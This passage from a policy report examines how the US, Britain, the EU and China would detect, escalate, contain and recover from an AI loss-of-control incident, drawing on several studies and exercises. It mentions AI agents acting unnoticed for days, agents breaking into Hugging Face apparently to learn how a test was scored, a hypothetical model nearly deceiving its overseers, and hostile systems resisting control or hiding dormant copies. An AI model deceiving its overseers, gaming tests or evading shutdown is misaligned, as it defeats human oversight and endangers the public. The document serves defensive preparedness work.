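Research on loss of control finds weaknesses in detection, well before a government would have to shut anything down. Developers do most of the detection through their own tests and monitoring, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). But a model may behave differently during a test, and users can run a downloaded model without any monitoring. In AISI's own accident in July 2026, three days passed before anyone noticed what the agents were doing.

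**Escalation** is the decision to treat an incident as an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for it, and the same problem delayed the European officials. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that containment should depend on the cause of the incident. For accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can intervene, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt trading on a stock exchange, which are quick to reset after a false alarm. For a system that deliberately resists control, he recommends steps that officials authorise one at a time. Officials might first isolate a few machines, then shut down networks and data centres,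 and in an extreme case switch off power grids.

Even after containment, dormant copies of a hostile system might remain on other devices. Gruetzemacher therefore wants responders to eliminate the threat before they relax any restrictions.

Recovery could be extremely harmful because the shutdown itself might interrupt supplies of food, medicine and electricity. Backup supplies would reduce the damage and make leaders more willing to order a shutdown in time.

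Distinguishing accidents from deliberate resistance helps in designing safeguards but could be hard in a crisis, as the RAND players found when they tried to identify their attacker. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in deliberately, but METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored, which was neither a simple accident nor an attempt to escape human control. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his framework, so a government would have to add a way to tell such cases apart. It would also need safeguards against false alarms, since switching off a power grid could kill people even if there was no rogue AI.

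The four governments have assigned some of this work, mostly to bodies with other main duties.

| Stage | United States | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | CAISI and the NSA test models with developers' consent | AISI does the same | The AI Office receives mandatory incident reports | Local officials must report possible emergencies |
| Escalation | No federal plan for dangerous capabilities | Ministers can convene COBR, but the risk register treats AI as a chronic problem | No agreed trigger | General emergency levels, with no separate class for AI |
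| Containment | Cyber agencies, for ordinary incidents | Cyber agencies, for ordinary attacks | The AI Office can restrict a model on the market, and member states handle national security | Probably the Cyberspace Administration |

In all four cases, recovery would fall mainly to the authorities and companies that already restore services after a flood or a cyberattack. This is reasonable, because a hospital needs its records back regardless of what deleted them. But those organisations would need to know whether their computers still held a copy of the model before reconnecting them.

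### Emergency preparedness in Washington

The most detailed proposals for the federal government are more than two years old. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three emergencies: a system that escapes human control, the foreign theft of a powerful model, and users who get past a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons.

In a loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a company uses its new model to automate research, which makes progress about ten times faster. Tests show that the model can almost deceive the scientists who oversee it, but the company continues because it fears that a less careful competitor will overtake it. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in the government to call. This problem would be among the cheapest to fix, and Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise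 an AI emergency.

They made ten recommendations, and by December 2026 the government had taken partial steps towards a few of them. They wanted auditors inside AI companies, similar to the inspectors stationed at nuclear plants. The White House accord does require outside auditors, but the companies choose the auditors, who report to company boards. They also recommended a channel for urgent warnings, which the agreement with China provides. The government had made less progress on emergency plans and regular drills. Congress left war games and crisis plans out of the 2025 defence law, and Clayton's Super Intelligence Force is due to write a policy report but has no published role in an emergency.

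Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that this neglect arises because a few organisations pay for preparation while the benefits are spread widely. A cloud company that builds a rapid shutdown system, for example, also protects its competitors' customers. Mengesha suggests advance commitments, shared procedures and a permanent forum for governments and companies to coordinate, all of which have precedents in nuclear safety and pandemic planning.

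A government that favours industry can still prepare for crises in this way, because hotlines and drills do not delay the release of models. The think tank CNAS (2025) accepts that the Trump administration puts innovation first, but argues that the administration still needs to assess risks and be able to respond quickly.

### Do plans for unprecedented events give false confidence?

A plan for an unprecedented event could give a government a false sense of security. One witness warned a British parliamentary committee about the tendency to produce a magnificent strategy, "sigh with relief" and then do very little.

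Britain's experience with Covid-19 supports the objection. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, so the government had prepared for a pandemic. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the preparations did not anticipate a virus that people could spread without symptoms, and that this made the response ineffective. Asking sick people to stay at home is much less useful when people who feel well are spreading the disease.

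This is a stronger argument against preparing for one expected crisis than against preparing at all. A later review of the government's risk assessment recommended a wider range of scenarios and more attention to how risks affect one another. An AI plan that assumed criminals were misusing a company's chatbot might rely on the company to switch it off. That plan would fail if the criminals had downloaded the model, and officials were unprepared for this in the second turn of the European exercises.

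Some preparations would have helped with any virus. Chatham House (2026) studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, according to Mengesha and colleagues, people built the networks needed for the response during the crisis instead of beforehand. In an AI crisis, these networks would need to include developers, because private companies hold most of the data on what models can do and how they fail. Chatham House also recommends modular plans, whose parts officials can combine to suit the crisis they face. The pandemic showed that a narrow plan can fail badly, though it does not prove that a broader one would have worked.

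The RAND exercises seem to have reduced confidence, since many players concluded that the United States could not cope with the attack. False confidence is more likely later, after a government has written the missing plan and stopped testing it. American emergency planners' scenarios from the mid-2000s continued to shape the official list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. Mengesha and colleagues therefore want governments to revise their scenarios and scores whenever they see warning signs agreed in advance. For AI, that could mean several revisions a year, because new models have quickly outgrown AISI's tests.
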